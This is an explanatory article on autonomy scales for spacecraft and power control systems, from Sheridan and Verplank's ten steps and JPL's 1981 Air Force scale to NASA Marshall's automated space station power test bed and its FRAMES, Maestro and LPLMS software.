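# Autonomy Levels in Power and Spacecraft Control Systems in the 1990s

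## What is a level of autonomy, and why did engineers want one?

A level of autonomy is a step on a scale that grades how much a machine does without people, or how much of a job a person leaves to it. Engineers in the United States began to write such scales in the late 1970s, for undersea robots and soon afterwards for military satellites. In the 1990s NASA built systems that let an operator change the level, giving the computer all of a job, part of it or none. Much of this work concerned electric power aboard spacecraft, where a person or a computer has to decide many times a day which equipment stays on.

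### Automation, autonomy and supervisory control

Automation means that a machine carries out a task that a person would otherwise do. Autonomy is a system's capacity to decide and act without outside control. A washing machine is highly automated but has very little autonomy, since it runs its programme unaided but somebody has to choose the programme. NASA's engineers sometimes distinguished between the two terms. *Systems view of power systems autonomy*, a 1984 conference paper from NASA headquarters, described a future space station as needing automated operation and "eventually some degree of autonomous" operation.

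Supervisory control lies between manual control and full automation: a person sets goals and watches while a computer runs the process directly. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) gave the standard definition in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council. One or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, monitor it, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes the control loop, which is the cycle of measuring, comparing with a target, correcting and measuring again. A thermostat closes a control loop when it keeps a room at the temperature the householder has picked. The arrangement is the same in the workshop's larger examples, which were nuclear power plants, modern aircraft and military command systems.

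Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, listed six jobs that remain for the supervisor: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, noticing when it has failed or finished, intervening, and learning from what happened. He also divided the computer into two parts, one near the person, which uses the person's language, and one near the task. The link between them often carries little data or carries it late, a problem familiar to spacecraft operators.

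Engineers did not yet know how to build such systems well. Sheridan and Hennessy called designers "neophytes" and remarked that industry and government were adopting the technology whether or not design methods were ready. They also pointed out that when a person no longer controls a system by hand, the system depends on that person's judgement and is vulnerable to mistakes in it.

### The ten steps of 1978

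The best-known scale comes from the sea. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control unmanned underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. (A teleoperator is a remote machine with sensors and moving parts that lets a person work somewhere too far off or too dangerous to go.) Thomas Sheridan's own later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains the purpose of the scale. People at the time tended to think that a system was either automated or it was not, and he and Verplank wanted to show the ground in between. They set it out for a single decision, roughly as follows:

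1. The person does the whole job of deciding and turns the result over to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer works out the options and the person chooses.
3. The computer works out the options and recommends one, which the person is free to ignore.
4. The computer selects one action, and the person does it or doesn't.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
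6. The computer selects an action and gives notice early enough for the person to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and reports only if, by its own reckoning, the person ought to know.
10. The computer determines whether the job needs doing at all, does it if so, and again determines whether to report.

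The steps in the list differ in who proposes an action, who approves it, who carries it out, and who is told about it. Over steps 2 to 4, the machine takes over the proposing. Steps 5 and 6 concern the person's approval. From step 7 on, that approval is no longer needed, and steps 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person finds out afterwards.

Suppose, for example, that a spacecraft's batteries are running low and its computer has found that switching off a heater would save enough power.

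At step 3, the screen lists several things the operator could turn off, such as the heater, a radio transmitter or an experiment, and marks the heater as the recommended choice. An operator who knows that this heater keeps a fuel line from freezing can turn off the experiment instead.

At step 5, the computer has already picked the heater to switch off and waits for approval. An operator who knows about the fuel line can refuse. But if the spacecraft is behind the planet and out of radio contact, it can't receive approval, so the heater stays on and the batteries keep draining.

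At step 6 the computer announces that it will turn the heater off in ten minutes, and it now goes ahead unless the operator objects. If the operator is out of contact, is busy, or has misread the message, the heater goes off and the fuel line may freeze.

At step 8 the heater goes off, and the operator learns of it by asking. In practice, the operator needs a reason to ask, such as an odd temperature reading an hour later.

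The largest change in the scale is arguably between steps 5 and 6, where a missing answer begins to count as a yes instead of a no. The step numbers don't show the size of this change because they only rank the steps, so a system at step 8 is not twice as automated as one at step 4.

The scale also applies to only one decision, while a spacecraft makes thousands, of different kinds. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, later allowed a single system to have different levels for different functions, so a computer might gather data on its own but need permission to act on it. Critics also complained that the scale doesn't help an engineer choose a level, but according to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the original report was never intended to. McDaniel did offer a rule for choosing in *Rules for Fighter Cockpit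 Automation*. He also used ten levels, of "delegated functionality", and held that the higher ones suit functions that are highly reliable and whose failure would matter little. By that rule, the heater could go to step 8 only if it was highly reliable and nothing important would freeze if it failed.

### Independence and authority

The word "level" can measure two different things, and much confusion comes from running them together.

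One kind of autonomy is independence from people, meaning how long a system can run unattended and how much can go wrong before it needs help. This could be measured in days without contact or in the number of staff on shift. The other is the division of authority between person and machine, meaning which decisions the machine may take and whether it must ask first. Sheridan and Verplank's scale measures authority, while the 0-to-10 scale that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory wrote for the US Air Force in 1981 mainly measures independence.

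A machine's authority to make decisions and its independence from human attention often rise together, since a spacecraft that needs permission for every action will not last long out of contact. But a machine can have one with very little of the other. A household circuit breaker cuts the current without anyone's approval, and its owner finds out when the lights go off. For that one decision, it has as much authority as any machine at step 7. Yet it has hardly any independence, because it cannot find the fault or restore the power, and somebody has to reset it. Conversely, a satellite that spent months only holding its panels towards the sun and waiting for orders would need almost no attention but would make almost no decisions.

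"Level 6 autonomy" means little unless the reader knows which scale it refers to. Engineers can raise a system's level on one scale by adding reserves and improving fault detection, but raising it on the other requires a person to give up some control.

### Why spacecraft engineers wanted machines to do more

Distance was one reason engineers wanted autonomy. When the probe Voyager 2 passed Neptune in 1989, its radio signals took a little over four hours to reach Earth, so even a correction sent immediately would have arrived more than eight hours after the fault. Satellites close to Earth pass out of view of any one ground station within minutes, and an electrical fault can do its damage much faster than that.

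Energy was another. *The SSM/PMAD Automated Test Bed Project* (SSM/PMAD stands for Space Station Module Power Management and Distribution), a presentation from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama in the early 1990s, compared a spacecraft with an ordinary house. In a house, the breakers trip only at high currents, so that nobody has to keep resetting them, and the occupants can use as much electricity as they can pay for. In a spacecraft, energy is the "most precious resource". Each piece of equipment needs different amounts of power at different times, and a team of schedulers has to fit these demands within what the solar panels and batteries can supply. If one item draws more than its allotment, the operators must either switch it off or take the energy from something else. Engineers call switching equipment off in this way load shedding, and the heater in the example above is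 a case of it.

Staffing was another cost. Skylab, the first American space station, had a power system of 8 kilowatts, about what a few electric ovens draw. Walls, Hall and Lollar report in *Augmentation of the Space Station Module Power Management and Distribution Breadboard* that 15 to 20 ground staff were needed to monitor and control it, and that the astronauts at times had to do a great deal of work to correct faults. The Marshall presentation gives a similar figure of twenty ground staff, plus a crew of three, though the crew had a whole station to run and did not work on the power system full time.

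After the last crew left Skylab, engineers evaluated its power system and made ten recommendations for later spacecraft. According to Walls and colleagues, automation could meet seven of them. That count should be treated with some caution, since Walls and colleagues were building an automated power system themselves and do not list the ten recommendations, but it was part of the reason Marshall took up the subject. In 1978, the year of the undersea scale, Marshall began work with the contractor TRW on a power system that could manage itself. The reference design was a 250-kilowatt-class satellite, which would have needed between 470 and 625 people on the ground at Skylab's ratio of staff to power. Planners would not have increased staff in direct proportion to power, but even a small fraction of that number would have been expensive to employ every day for years.

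Engineers hoped to run larger systems without adding staff. *The SSM/PMAD Automated Test Bed Project* held that staff numbers could stay constant as the planned space station grew, and suggested that operators might need less technical expertise as the displays improved. The second claim fits poorly with what Sheridan and Hennessy had said about supervisors. If the computer handles the ordinary cases, people are left with the unusual ones, and it is hard to see why those should need less expertise. Both claims were forecasts, and the presentation offered no trials with operators to support them.

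### NASA's Systems Autonomy programme

By the end of 1987, these motives had led NASA to budget for work on autonomy. *Systems Autonomy Technology* (1987) set out a roughly ten-year plan, starting in 1988 and led by NASA's Ames Research Center in California, to develop and demonstrate "intelligent autonomous systems" for the space station, a lunar outpost by 2005 and a Mars outpost by 2015. The planners warned that without enough automation, astronauts would spend their time on housekeeping instead of research, ground operations would grow larger and costlier, and missions would fail because of unforeseen anomalies.

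NASA divided its work on automation and robotics into two roughly equal parts. Ames took the systems that had to plan and decide for themselves, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory took telerobotics, in which a human operator stays in the control loop. This division sorted whole machines into two classes, which is close to the either-or thinking that Sheridan and Verplank had tried to counter nine years earlier.

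The planners knew that their existing software was limited. It consisted mostly of expert systems, programs that reason from rules based on specialists' knowledge. These systems were small, worked alone, and ran too slowly for urgent decisions. They were also "fragile", meaning they began to fail rapidly at the limits of their rules, and engineers lacked good methods for testing them against situations nobody had anticipated. The plan called for software that could make diagnoses and planning decisions in milliseconds and decide reliably in such unanticipated situations.

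Progress was to come through a series of demonstrations on the station's equipment:

- in 1988, control of one subsystem, the one that manages heat;
- in 1990, heat and electric power together, with two expert systems cooperating;
- in 1993, more than two subsystems under a hierarchy of control;
- later in the decade, several subsystems with the control distributed among them.

A second series dealt with work on the ground: monitoring communications in the Space Shuttle's flight control room, diagnosing faults in launch equipment, and watching data from probes, including Voyager at Neptune.

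Each step in the first series added subsystems, but none specified how much authority would pass from people to the machine. Some of the demonstrations were modest by that measure. The 1988 heat-control system was to run "autonomously", yet it would offer only "correction advice" for the faults it diagnosed, which belongs around step 3 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The flight control room program was to assist the controllers and reduce the number of specialists supporting them from the back room. This increased independence in the sense of needing fewer staff, but it left the decisions with the controllers.

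NASA budgeted about $65 million for the programme over fiscal years 1988 to 1992, or $59.3 million before support costs. Of that $59.3 million, $3.1 million was for methods of validating the expert systems and $2.2 million, under 4 per cent, was for designing the interface between operator and machine. The interface's true share was probably higher, because some display work fell under the separate demonstrations, but most of the money was plainly for making machines that could operate on their own.

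## How did the 1981 Air Force scale rank spacecraft from 0 to 10?

The US Air Force wanted satellites that could operate without ground control several years before NASA budgeted for its own programme, partly because it had to plan for war. Around 1980, people on the ground planned a military satellite's manoeuvres, managed its batteries and worked out what to do when something broke, so an enemy could eventually disable the satellite by attacking its ground station.

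In March 1980 the Air Force commissioned the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) to lead a study of the problem. *Final Report of the Autonomous Spacecraft Maintenance Study Group* (Marshall and Low, 1981) describes three workshops at which engineers from industry, universities and NASA compared six kinds of spacecraft, including the GPS navigation satellites and the Voyager probes. Each performed some functions on its own, but none could operate entirely alone, mainly because nobody had required it. The group worried about ordinary failures as well as attacks. Operators make mistakes, and a satellite that waits for them to diagnose a fault may be out of service for hours or days, whereas an on-board computer might restore service in seconds.

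JPL then wrote *Goals for Air Force Autonomous Spacecraft* (Marshall, 1981) for the Air Force's new autonomy programme. It lists the programme's aims in order: surviving failures on board, surviving hostile acts, and depending less on ground stations. It describes the 0-to-10 scale as "a rough quantification" of how well a spacecraft can operate by itself. Engineers were to use the scale to assess existing designs and measure progress.

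Marshall defined autonomy as an extra capability, designed into a spacecraft, to carry out tasks and make decisions on board without ground intervention or control. He distinguished it from performance, which is what the satellite does when everything works, and from the sturdiness of its parts. A satellite with excellent parts might run for years without a fault and still have very little autonomy.

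### The eleven levels

Each level includes everything below it, so the table gives only what each one adds.

| Level | What the spacecraft can do | What happens after a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Obeys a fixed list of commands as they arrive. It can't store them for later, check them, or control its own position and rate of turn. | It has no spare units. |
| 1 | Senses and corrects its own position and rate of turn. Stores a sequence of commands and runs it at set times. | It may be able to carry on with poorer performance. |
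| 2 | Carries out certain critical events when its own sensors call for them, instead of by the clock. | It has spare units, but people on the ground have to switch them in. |
| 3 | Recognises certain dangerous faults that engineers listed in advance. | It puts itself into safe mode, and the ground restores normal service. |
| 4 | Runs stored command sequences set off by the time or by events in the mission. May check new instructions for errors of form, such as a wrong sign. | The ground still has to restore normal service. |
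| 5 | Tolerates faults that engineers listed in advance. | It switches in a spare by itself or, if none is left, does the best it can with what remains. |
| 6 | Turns a general instruction into a detailed sequence of commands, and checks the sequence before running it. | As at Level 5. |
| 7 | Responds to changes in its surroundings that engineers listed in advance, for example by changing orbit to escape a threat. | It can also change orbit to make up for worn or damaged equipment. |
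| 8 | Operates successfully in spite of undiscovered design errors. | It survives faults that come from the design itself. |
| 9 | Works out new tasks and reorganises itself to suit changes that engineers anticipated. | In a group of satellites, the others may rearrange themselves when one fails. |
| 10 | Does the same for changes that nobody anticipated, with mission objectives that can change automatically. | It manages its remaining resources so that it can still adapt. |

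Level 3 is the first level at which the spacecraft responds to a fault by itself, by entering safe mode. Its computer matches the fault to one on its list, switches the spacecraft to a state in which it can survive, and waits for people on the ground to find the cause and fix it.

At Level 5 the spacecraft completes the recovery itself. Suppose a communications satellite loses the sensor it uses to find the Earth. At Level 3 it makes itself safe and may stop relaying messages until an operator switches to the spare sensor. At Level 5 it switches to the spare and resumes relaying messages. It can do this only if engineers put that fault on the list and the spare still works.

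Below Level 6, people write every command sequence, even where the spacecraft determines when to run one. At Level 6, an operator might order the satellite to a new position, and the on-board computer would work out the thruster firings, check them and carry them out. Marshall thought operators might give such orders in a "pseudo-English language". Level 6 would save operators a lot of work, but it wouldn't by itself make the satellite better at surviving a fault.

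Level 8 is harder to define than Level 5 because it concerns latent design errors, which nobody has found, rather than faults that somebody anticipated. One example is a programming mistake that matters only when two rare events coincide. An identical spare doesn't help, because it contains the same mistake. A second program written by a different team might help, and Marshall and Low listed fault-tolerant software as a research topic for the 1990s. But it is hard to see how the Air Force could have confirmed that a satellite had reached Level 8, since engineers can only test for errors they have imagined.

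Levels 3, 5, 7 and 9 depend on people having foreseen the dangerous faults, the recoverable faults, the threats and the changes in the environment, respectively. A Level 10 spacecraft must also cope with changes in its surroundings that nobody foresaw. Marshall wrote that its mission objectives should therefore be "adaptive and automatically reprogrammable", which would let the spacecraft change its goals as well as its methods.

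### The Level 5 target and its conditions

The Air Force was asking only for Level 5, the one level that Marshall's policy goals describe. A satellite was to run for 60 days after its last update from the ground with no loss of performance, and for up to six months with performance within limits acceptable to its mission. Marshall and Low had given the same two figures about two months earlier, describing them as worthwhile goals that might vary by mission.

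Several conditions came with the target, and together they kept the ground in charge whenever it could make contact.

- The ground must have executive control over what the satellite does by itself, and faults must not block that control.
- The satellite must be ready to receive commands at any time while it is running autonomously.
- It must send a message to the ground at the first opportunity after it has taken a management action by itself.
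- It must keep an audit trail, a record from which people can reconstruct its faults, its corrections and the state of its supplies. The stored data had to cover up to six months.
- The ground must be able to reprogram the software behind the autonomous functions.

The condition on executive control means designers need another path for override commands, because an override that has to pass through a faulty computer fails with it. Marshall limited the requirement to single faults and to combinations of faults that do not happen simultaneously.

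The satellite sent a message after acting autonomously, which resembles step 7 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer always reports what it did. It only had to provide information about faults on request, which is closer to step 8. An operator might therefore learn that the satellite had acted but have to ask why.

Pivirotto (1981), in *Assessment of Autonomous Options for the DSCS III Satellite System*, explains why JPL wanted software that could be changed in flight. Engineers could give a spacecraft more autonomy as their confidence in it grew, correct mistakes that only showed up in space, and compensate for spares it had already used.

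Levels 6 to 10 have no policy goals. Each level includes the ones below it, so the conditions arguably carry over, but the descriptions of the higher levels do not mention them. It is unclear, for example, whether ground controllers could veto a new objective adopted by a Level 10 spacecraft. Executive control covers "autonomous management activities", but Marshall did not discuss whether these include choosing an objective.

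### Grading a real satellite

In 1981, Donna Pivirotto's team at JPL tried the scale on the design of DSCS III, the third generation of the Defense Satellite Communications System. These satellites relayed military messages from positions above the equator and had to keep working through jamming and nuclear war. The team worked almost entirely from documents because the contractor's engineers were busy with the first satellite.

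The grading is illustrated by DSCS III's 80-minute timer on battery discharge, which could put the satellite into a survival mode, its version of safe mode. The satellite then switched off all nonessential equipment, including the communications payload, sent an alert, and stayed in that state until it received a command from the ground. This was crude load shedding, because the timer measured how long the batteries had been discharging, not how much charge they had lost. Pivirotto suggested measuring the discharge directly, so that the satellite would shut down its payload only when necessary.

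A satellite belongs at Level 3 if it only recognises a listed condition, protects itself and waits for the ground. It belongs at Level 4 if it can also run stored command sequences in response to mission events and guard its stored data against corruption. A Level 4 satellite still waits for the ground in the same way, so an operator who receives an alert has the same amount of work to do at either level.

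The scale has no proper place for a satellite that has a higher-level ability but lacks a lower-level one. For example, a satellite might detect an approaching object and avoid it using a manoeuvre that engineers wrote before launch. Responding to an outside threat is a Level 7 ability, but Level 7 includes Level 6, which requires a satellite to compose and check its own command sequences. This satellite cannot do that, so Level 7 would overstate its abilities, while Level 5 would leave out its response to threats.

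Such a satellite was plausible even in 1981. Marshall's detailed goals supporting Level 5 include a navigation system that can carry out an evasive manoeuvre, though he did not specify whether the satellite or the ground would determine that one was needed.

Pivirotto's team partly avoided the difficulty by grading each function of DSCS III separately. The grades ranged from 0 to 5 and averaged about 2 or 3. Services to the payload, such as power, temperature control and pointing, mostly received grades around Level 3 because much of their control was already built into the hardware or software. The team graded managing supplies at Level 1 or 2 and maintaining the satellite's health at about Level 2, because people on the ground directed almost all of this work. Ground staff also directed every manoeuvre that kept the satellite in its assigned position.

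One weak function can matter more than the average suggests. DSCS III had to stay within a tenth of a degree of its position, which could require a correction every few days, and it could not make these corrections without help from the ground. The team concluded that the existing satellite could not operate alone for even 60 days, however well it controlled its temperature.

Raising the satellite to Level 5 was possible but would have been close to a redesign. The team estimated that the additions would add 55 to 131 kilograms to a satellite that weighed at most 860 kilograms without fuel, and would draw 47 to 127 watts. These rough figures left out changes to the structure and propulsion system. The equipment that would sustain the satellite for 60 days would also sustain it for six months, so the longer target required little extra.

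The team expected more trouble from the software than from the hardware. A Level 5 DSCS III might need as many as ten working processors and about as much active memory as Galileo, the Jupiter probe that JPL was then building. Galileo's engineers were finding the design and checking of such a system "formidable". The new computers could also conflict with each other. The fault manager might need to avoid a damaged fuel tank when using that tank would better help the pointing system keep the satellite balanced, and the navigation system's manoeuvres would also affect the choice. The satellite would need a way to resolve such conflicts on board.

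Pivirotto thought autonomy could conceivably reduce the spacecraft control staff to zero, but only if engineers fully validated a Level 5 satellite or handed some of the work to the payload operators. If they tested less before launch, someone would have to monitor the autonomous functions more afterwards.

### Later scales for spacecraft

European engineers have used a shorter scale since the 2000s. It belongs to a standard from ECSS, the European Cooperation for Space Standardization, through which the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry agree on common rules. ECSS (2005) included tables of autonomy levels in the first issue. GMV's *Autonomy in Space Systems*, a web page from an aerospace company, reproduces the standard's four levels for carrying out a mission:

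- **E1:** the ground controls the spacecraft in real time, with a few stored commands for safety.
- **E2:** the spacecraft stores commands from the ground and runs them to a timetable.
- **E3:** the spacecraft adapts to events by running procedures stored on board.
- **E4:** the spacecraft receives goals, plans how to reach them, and plans again if necessary.

These levels differ in how people specify the work. At E2 they write a timetable, at E3 rules for responding to events, and at E4 only goals. Very roughly, E2 corresponds to Level 1 on the 1981 scale, E3 to Level 4 and E4 to Level 6. *LLMSat* (2024), a paper on using a large language model to run a spacecraft, splits E4 in two, because a simple goal fixed in advance demands much less than one that requires a series of experiments, each depending on the results of the last.

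The 2005 and 2008 issues of the standard graded fault recovery separately from levels E1 to E4, with one level for reaching a safe configuration after a failure and a higher one for returning to normal operations. The current version, ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025), no longer lists those two levels, but it calls for spacecraft to recover from many faults without help, much as at Level 5 of the 1981 scale. A spacecraft should enter safe mode only when a fault threatens a critical function of the whole spacecraft, and the ground must then control the recovery, as at Level 3.

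The standard also has its own version of executive control. The ground must be able to disable any on-board function that handles faults, except passive hardware such as fuses. In normal operation, a disabled autonomous function must stay off until the ground enables it again. Marshall had asked for something similar in 1981, but two groups of engineers who both operate distant machines could easily have arrived at the same rule separately.

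A group from the US Space Force, NASA, the National Reconnaissance Office and their contractors proposed two scales, each from 1 to 9, for a different purpose in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022). One grades how mature an autonomous system is, and the other grades how far people have reason to trust it.

Maturity depends on how well engineers have shown that the system works, how realistic its test environment has been, how complete the software is, and how well operators can work with it. One example is a spacecraft that docks with another autonomously. At readiness level 1, it is only an idea. By level 7, it is in orbit, testing its approach to a simulated second spacecraft to avoid the risk of a collision.

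Trust begins with the designer at level 1, then moves to a tester at level 3 and an operator at level 5. Level 9 requires the whole community of operators to accept and understand the system, including under conditions known to cause errors. High trust in an immature system counts as overconfidence.

Readiness levels don't measure how much a machine does by itself. A simple safe mode that has worked on many missions could be at level 9 with very little autonomy, while an untested proposal for a spacecraft that sets its own objectives would be near level 1.

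Baker and Phillips (2025), in *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels*, returned to grading autonomy itself, with six levels from 0 to 5 modelled on those for cars and aircraft. They wanted to give lawmakers, officials and the public a common language. At Level 0 the spacecraft can put itself into safe mode, and the ground does everything else. At Level 1 it also reports its own assessment of its situation. At Level 2 it predicts risks and proposes responses but must wait for the ground to start them.

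At Level 3 the spacecraft may handle faults and risks without approval, though it still submits plans for the mission as a whole. At Level 4 it also carries out those plans and reports the results, and people check on it regularly. At Level 5 it sets its own mission parameters and reports when asked, and people oversee it only occasionally.

Baker and Phillips's scale mainly measures authority, so it is closer to Sheridan and Verplank's than to Marshall's 1981 scale. A satellite that goes into safe mode and waits is at Level 3 or 4 on Marshall's scale but at Level 0 on Baker and Phillips's. Level 5 meant recovering from known faults on Marshall's scale, but means choosing the mission on theirs. They review more than a dozen earlier schemes, including the European one, but not Marshall's, so nothing in their paper suggests that they were adapting it.

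*Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025), a companion paper, extends the levels to groups of satellites and to ground stations. It keeps the same wording for groups. For ground stations, it replaces the ground with human operators in the definitions. This accounts for a satellite that depends completely on a ground station that is mostly a computer, a case Marshall's scale does not cover.

A single grade for a whole spacecraft still doesn't show the differences that Pivirotto's team found between the functions of DSCS III. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (2025) proposes building autonomy into every layer of a spacecraft, each with its own control loop and tasks. An engineer using that approach would consider what the battery controller may do by itself separately from what the power system that contains it may do.

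## How was the space station power test bed built to run without people?

Before NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center could hand the running of a power system to machines, somebody had to break it into separate jobs. The contractor Martin Marietta did so for a planned space station with 100 to 250 kilowatts of solar power, which had to last ten years and keep working when nobody was on board. Imamura, Moser and Veatch (1983), in *Power Subsystem Automation Study*, sorted the work into six classes:

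- **data handling:** collecting, processing and storing measurements;
- **monitoring:** working out which equipment is running, how healthy it is and how it is ageing;
- **routine control:** for example, pointing the solar panels and charging the batteries;
- **fault handling:** detecting a fault, isolating it and correcting it;
- **planning and operations:** fitting the equipment's timetable to the energy available;
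- **anomaly handling:** dealing with a problem for which nobody has programmed a response.

They concluded that the station could not meet its requirements unless machines did the first five, at least in part. Anomalies were different, since on earlier missions a group of experts would meet, study the data, propose experiments and work out a response. Imamura and colleagues demonstrated their method using the levels of the 1981 Air Force scale, which makes a similar distinction.

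In the study, autonomy meant using automated functions without outside intervention for a specified period, measured in days. People were partly a source of trouble, because a new crew or an ambiguous display could lead to an unintended shutdown.

### Who does which job?

Imamura and colleagues split each job into sensing, analysing and acting, and considered where each part should happen. They looked first at how quickly the system had to respond. If the voltage on a main power line rises too high, only dedicated hardware can react in time, but a computer can handle anything slower. They then chose between the power system's own computers, the station's central computer and the ground. A job could stay inside the power system if the fault began and could be corrected there, and the correction affected nothing else.

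Battery reconditioning, a treatment that restores some of a worn battery's capacity, shows how much this left open. The power system would do the sensing and carry out the treatment, but the analysis could be done in the power system, in the central computer or on the ground, where people had always done it. That choice would determine who or what had the authority to start the treatment, even though the wiring might be nearly the same in each case.

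The study recommended expert systems for slow, complicated work such as managing the batteries over many orbits, and for detecting and diagnosing faults, but not for correcting them. Imamura and colleagues thought that once a function was worth automating, the fundamental problem was to give designers and users enough confidence that the machine would do it reliably.

### Two earlier projects

Marshall already had some experience from the Autonomously Managed Power System (AMPS), which it had begun with TRW in 1978. According to *Autonomously Managed Electrical Power Systems* (Callis, 1986), NASA headquarters told Marshall in 1979 to design a spacecraft power system with ten times the capacity of any then being designed.

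The full design had 17 power channels of 16 kilowatts each. Marshall planned to build three as a working model, but money ran short and it built only one. That channel fed three main lines, or buses, which led to a single load centre, a unit that distributes power to a group of loads (equipment that draws power). Nine of the load centre's ten outlets could draw from either of two buses, and the tenth could draw from all three, so a computer could route power around a failed bus. A separate computer was to inject faults so that engineers could watch the response.

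In tests at TRW, the system balanced its loads across the equipment by itself. The software for planning energy use was still unwritten when the hardware reached Marshall in May 1986. By then the space station project had passed over AMPS. NASA had divided the station's power system among three centres and chosen alternating current, whereas AMPS used direct current. According to *The SSM/PMAD Automated Test Bed Project*, Marshall stopped AMPS shortly before it was complete. Marshall kept the project's main idea of using many small computers and doing as much of the computing as possible close to the equipment.

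The other project ran a working copy of the Hubble Space Telescope's power system day and night in a laboratory. Marshall wrote two expert systems for it, one for Hubble's original nickel-cadmium batteries and one for the nickel-hydrogen batteries that replaced them in the design. When a measurement went out of limits, the computer put the test bed into a safe state and telephoned an engineer. While the engineer travelled to the laboratory, the expert system worked out a diagnosis and an explanation. This saved time but gave the program no additional authority, because the engineer still made the repair.

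### Switches and computers

The Space Station Module Power Management and Distribution (SSM/PMAD) test bed combined the two lines of work. Marshall started it in 1984, with Martin Marietta as contractor, and had spent over $3.2 million on it by about 1991. It modelled the power distribution inside one module of Space Station Freedom, NASA's planned space station. The first version ran on alternating current, but Freedom's designers changed to direct current and Marshall rebuilt the test bed to match.

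The rebuilt version had two separate 120-volt buses, so that important equipment could draw from either. Each bus had a main switch rated at 15 kilowatts, then a row of 3-kilowatt switches, then 1-kilowatt switches in the load centres. Most of the loads were banks of resistors that drew up to 1 kilowatt each and stood in for experiments and other equipment. Resistors were convenient for testing, but they are much simpler loads than a pump or a furnace with its own electronics.

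In NASA's papers, Walls and colleagues put the total power at up to 30 kilowatts, while the later Marshall presentation put it at 18. The most likely explanation is that 30 kilowatts describes the design and 18 describes what Marshall had installed. Walls and colleagues describe five 3-kilowatt switches on each of the two buses, for a total of 30 kilowatts. The presentation describes three load centres, with room for two more. If each load centre took one 3-kilowatt feed from each bus, three would make 18 kilowatts and five would make 30.

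Most of the smaller switches were remote power controllers, which, unlike household breakers, stored the reason they tripped. They could trip on a surge of current, low voltage, a leak of current to ground, high temperature or a prolonged overload. Engineers measure a prolonged overload by multiplying the square of the current by the time it flows, which roughly tracks how much heat builds up in a wire. Twice the current heats the wire four times as fast, so the switch allows it for only a quarter of the time.

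Each load centre and each of the two distribution units above them had a local processor, which was an ordinary rack-mounted personal computer. The processor turned switches on and off according to a schedule, shed any load that drew more than its scheduled maximum, and moved a load to the second bus if the first failed. It also reported anything unusual to a workstation.

### FRAMES, Maestro and LPLMS

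Three larger programs worked above the local processors.

Maestro scheduled activities that a user chose from a library. It arranged them by priority so that they never needed more crew members, equipment or power than the station had. It also had to stay within the limits of each switch. For example, four 1-kilowatt experiments could not all run at once through one 3-kilowatt switch, even if the station had power to spare.

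*Automation in the Space Station Module Power Management and Distribution Breadboard* (Walls and Lollar, 1989) describes how the system divided the schedule for the switches into half-hour pieces called event lists. Each event list gave the times at which each switch should open or close and how much current it could pass. It also showed whether the system was allowed to turn the load off and on as a test, and whether the load could move to the second bus.

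The Load Priority List Management System, or LPLMS, ranked the loads by importance, and the ranking changed over time. For example, a crystal-growth experiment might be fairly unimportant on its first day, but an interruption near the end could ruin weeks of work. LPLMS sent the local processors a new list at least every 15 minutes, and sooner if something went wrong.

The Fault Recovery and Management Expert System (FRAMES) looked for the causes of faults. It received each schedule at the same time as the local processors, so it could compare the schedule with what the processors reported. It handled obvious faults that tripped a switch, less obvious faults, faults that set off other faults, and several unrelated faults at once.

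| Layer | Main work | Time scale |
|---|---|---|
| Remote power controllers | Cut off a faulty circuit and store the reason | Microseconds |
| Local processors | Follow the schedule, shed loads, move loads to the second bus | Milliseconds to seconds |
| FRAMES, Maestro, LPLMS | Diagnose faults, reschedule, rank the loads | Seconds to minutes |

The priority list let a fast computer use the results of a slow one. When power ran short, there might be no time to decide whether a crystal or a freezer mattered more. LPLMS ranked the loads beforehand, so the local processor only had to switch them off, starting at the bottom of the list. But the list could be almost 15 minutes old, so an experiment that had reached a delicate stage ten minutes earlier might still be near the bottom.

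### What happens in a short circuit

This example combines details from Walls and colleagues, Walls and Lollar, and the Marshall presentation. Suppose a furnace growing a crystal draws power from the first bus. The current passes through a 3-kilowatt switch, a cable to the load centre and the furnace's own 1-kilowatt switch. The cable's insulation fails, causing a short circuit.

1. The 3-kilowatt switch detects the surge, trips within microseconds and stores the reason. This protects the bus, but everything fed by that cable loses power. The smaller switches below it trip too, and they store low voltage as their reason.
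2. The load centre's local processor detects that the furnace has lost its supply. The event list allows the furnace to use the second bus, so the processor connects it there. The furnace has power again in less than three seconds, while loads with no second connection stay off.
3. The local processors report the tripped switches and the shed loads to the workstation.
4. FRAMES looks for one explanation that fits all the reports. A surge in the upper switch and low voltage in every switch below it point to a short circuit in between.
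5. FRAMES takes the damaged path out of service, notifies Maestro, marks the fault on a diagram of the system and shows the operator the reasoning behind the diagnosis.
6. Maestro makes a new schedule that avoids the damaged path. The local processors receive a new event list and a new priority list together, and the 15-minute clock starts again.

The furnace gets its power back before FRAMES has diagnosed the fault. This is reasonably safe because the local processor moves a load only when its supply fails. If the short circuit were inside the furnace, the furnace's own switch would trip while the supply above it kept working, so the processor would not connect the faulty furnace to the second bus and endanger that bus too.

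### How well did it work?

Weeks (1988), in *Automation of the space station core module power management and distribution system*, concluded that artificial intelligence was mature enough to begin using on spacecraft, including the station. Walls and Lollar were more measured a year later, writing that tests had shown the test bed to be "quite mature" at running by itself and reacting correctly to many faults, though it was still a development system. They did not report how many faults the engineers had tried or how many the system had missed, so its reliability is hard to judge.

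The reported weak points were mostly in the computers and the links between them. The workstation that ran FRAMES was at the limit of its capacity. A slow cable joined it to the computer that passed messages to the local processors, and that computer could communicate with only one processor at a time. The resulting delay does the most harm when a fault affects several load centres, because it produces several reports at once. Marshall replaced both machines with one faster workstation and connected everything by Ethernet.

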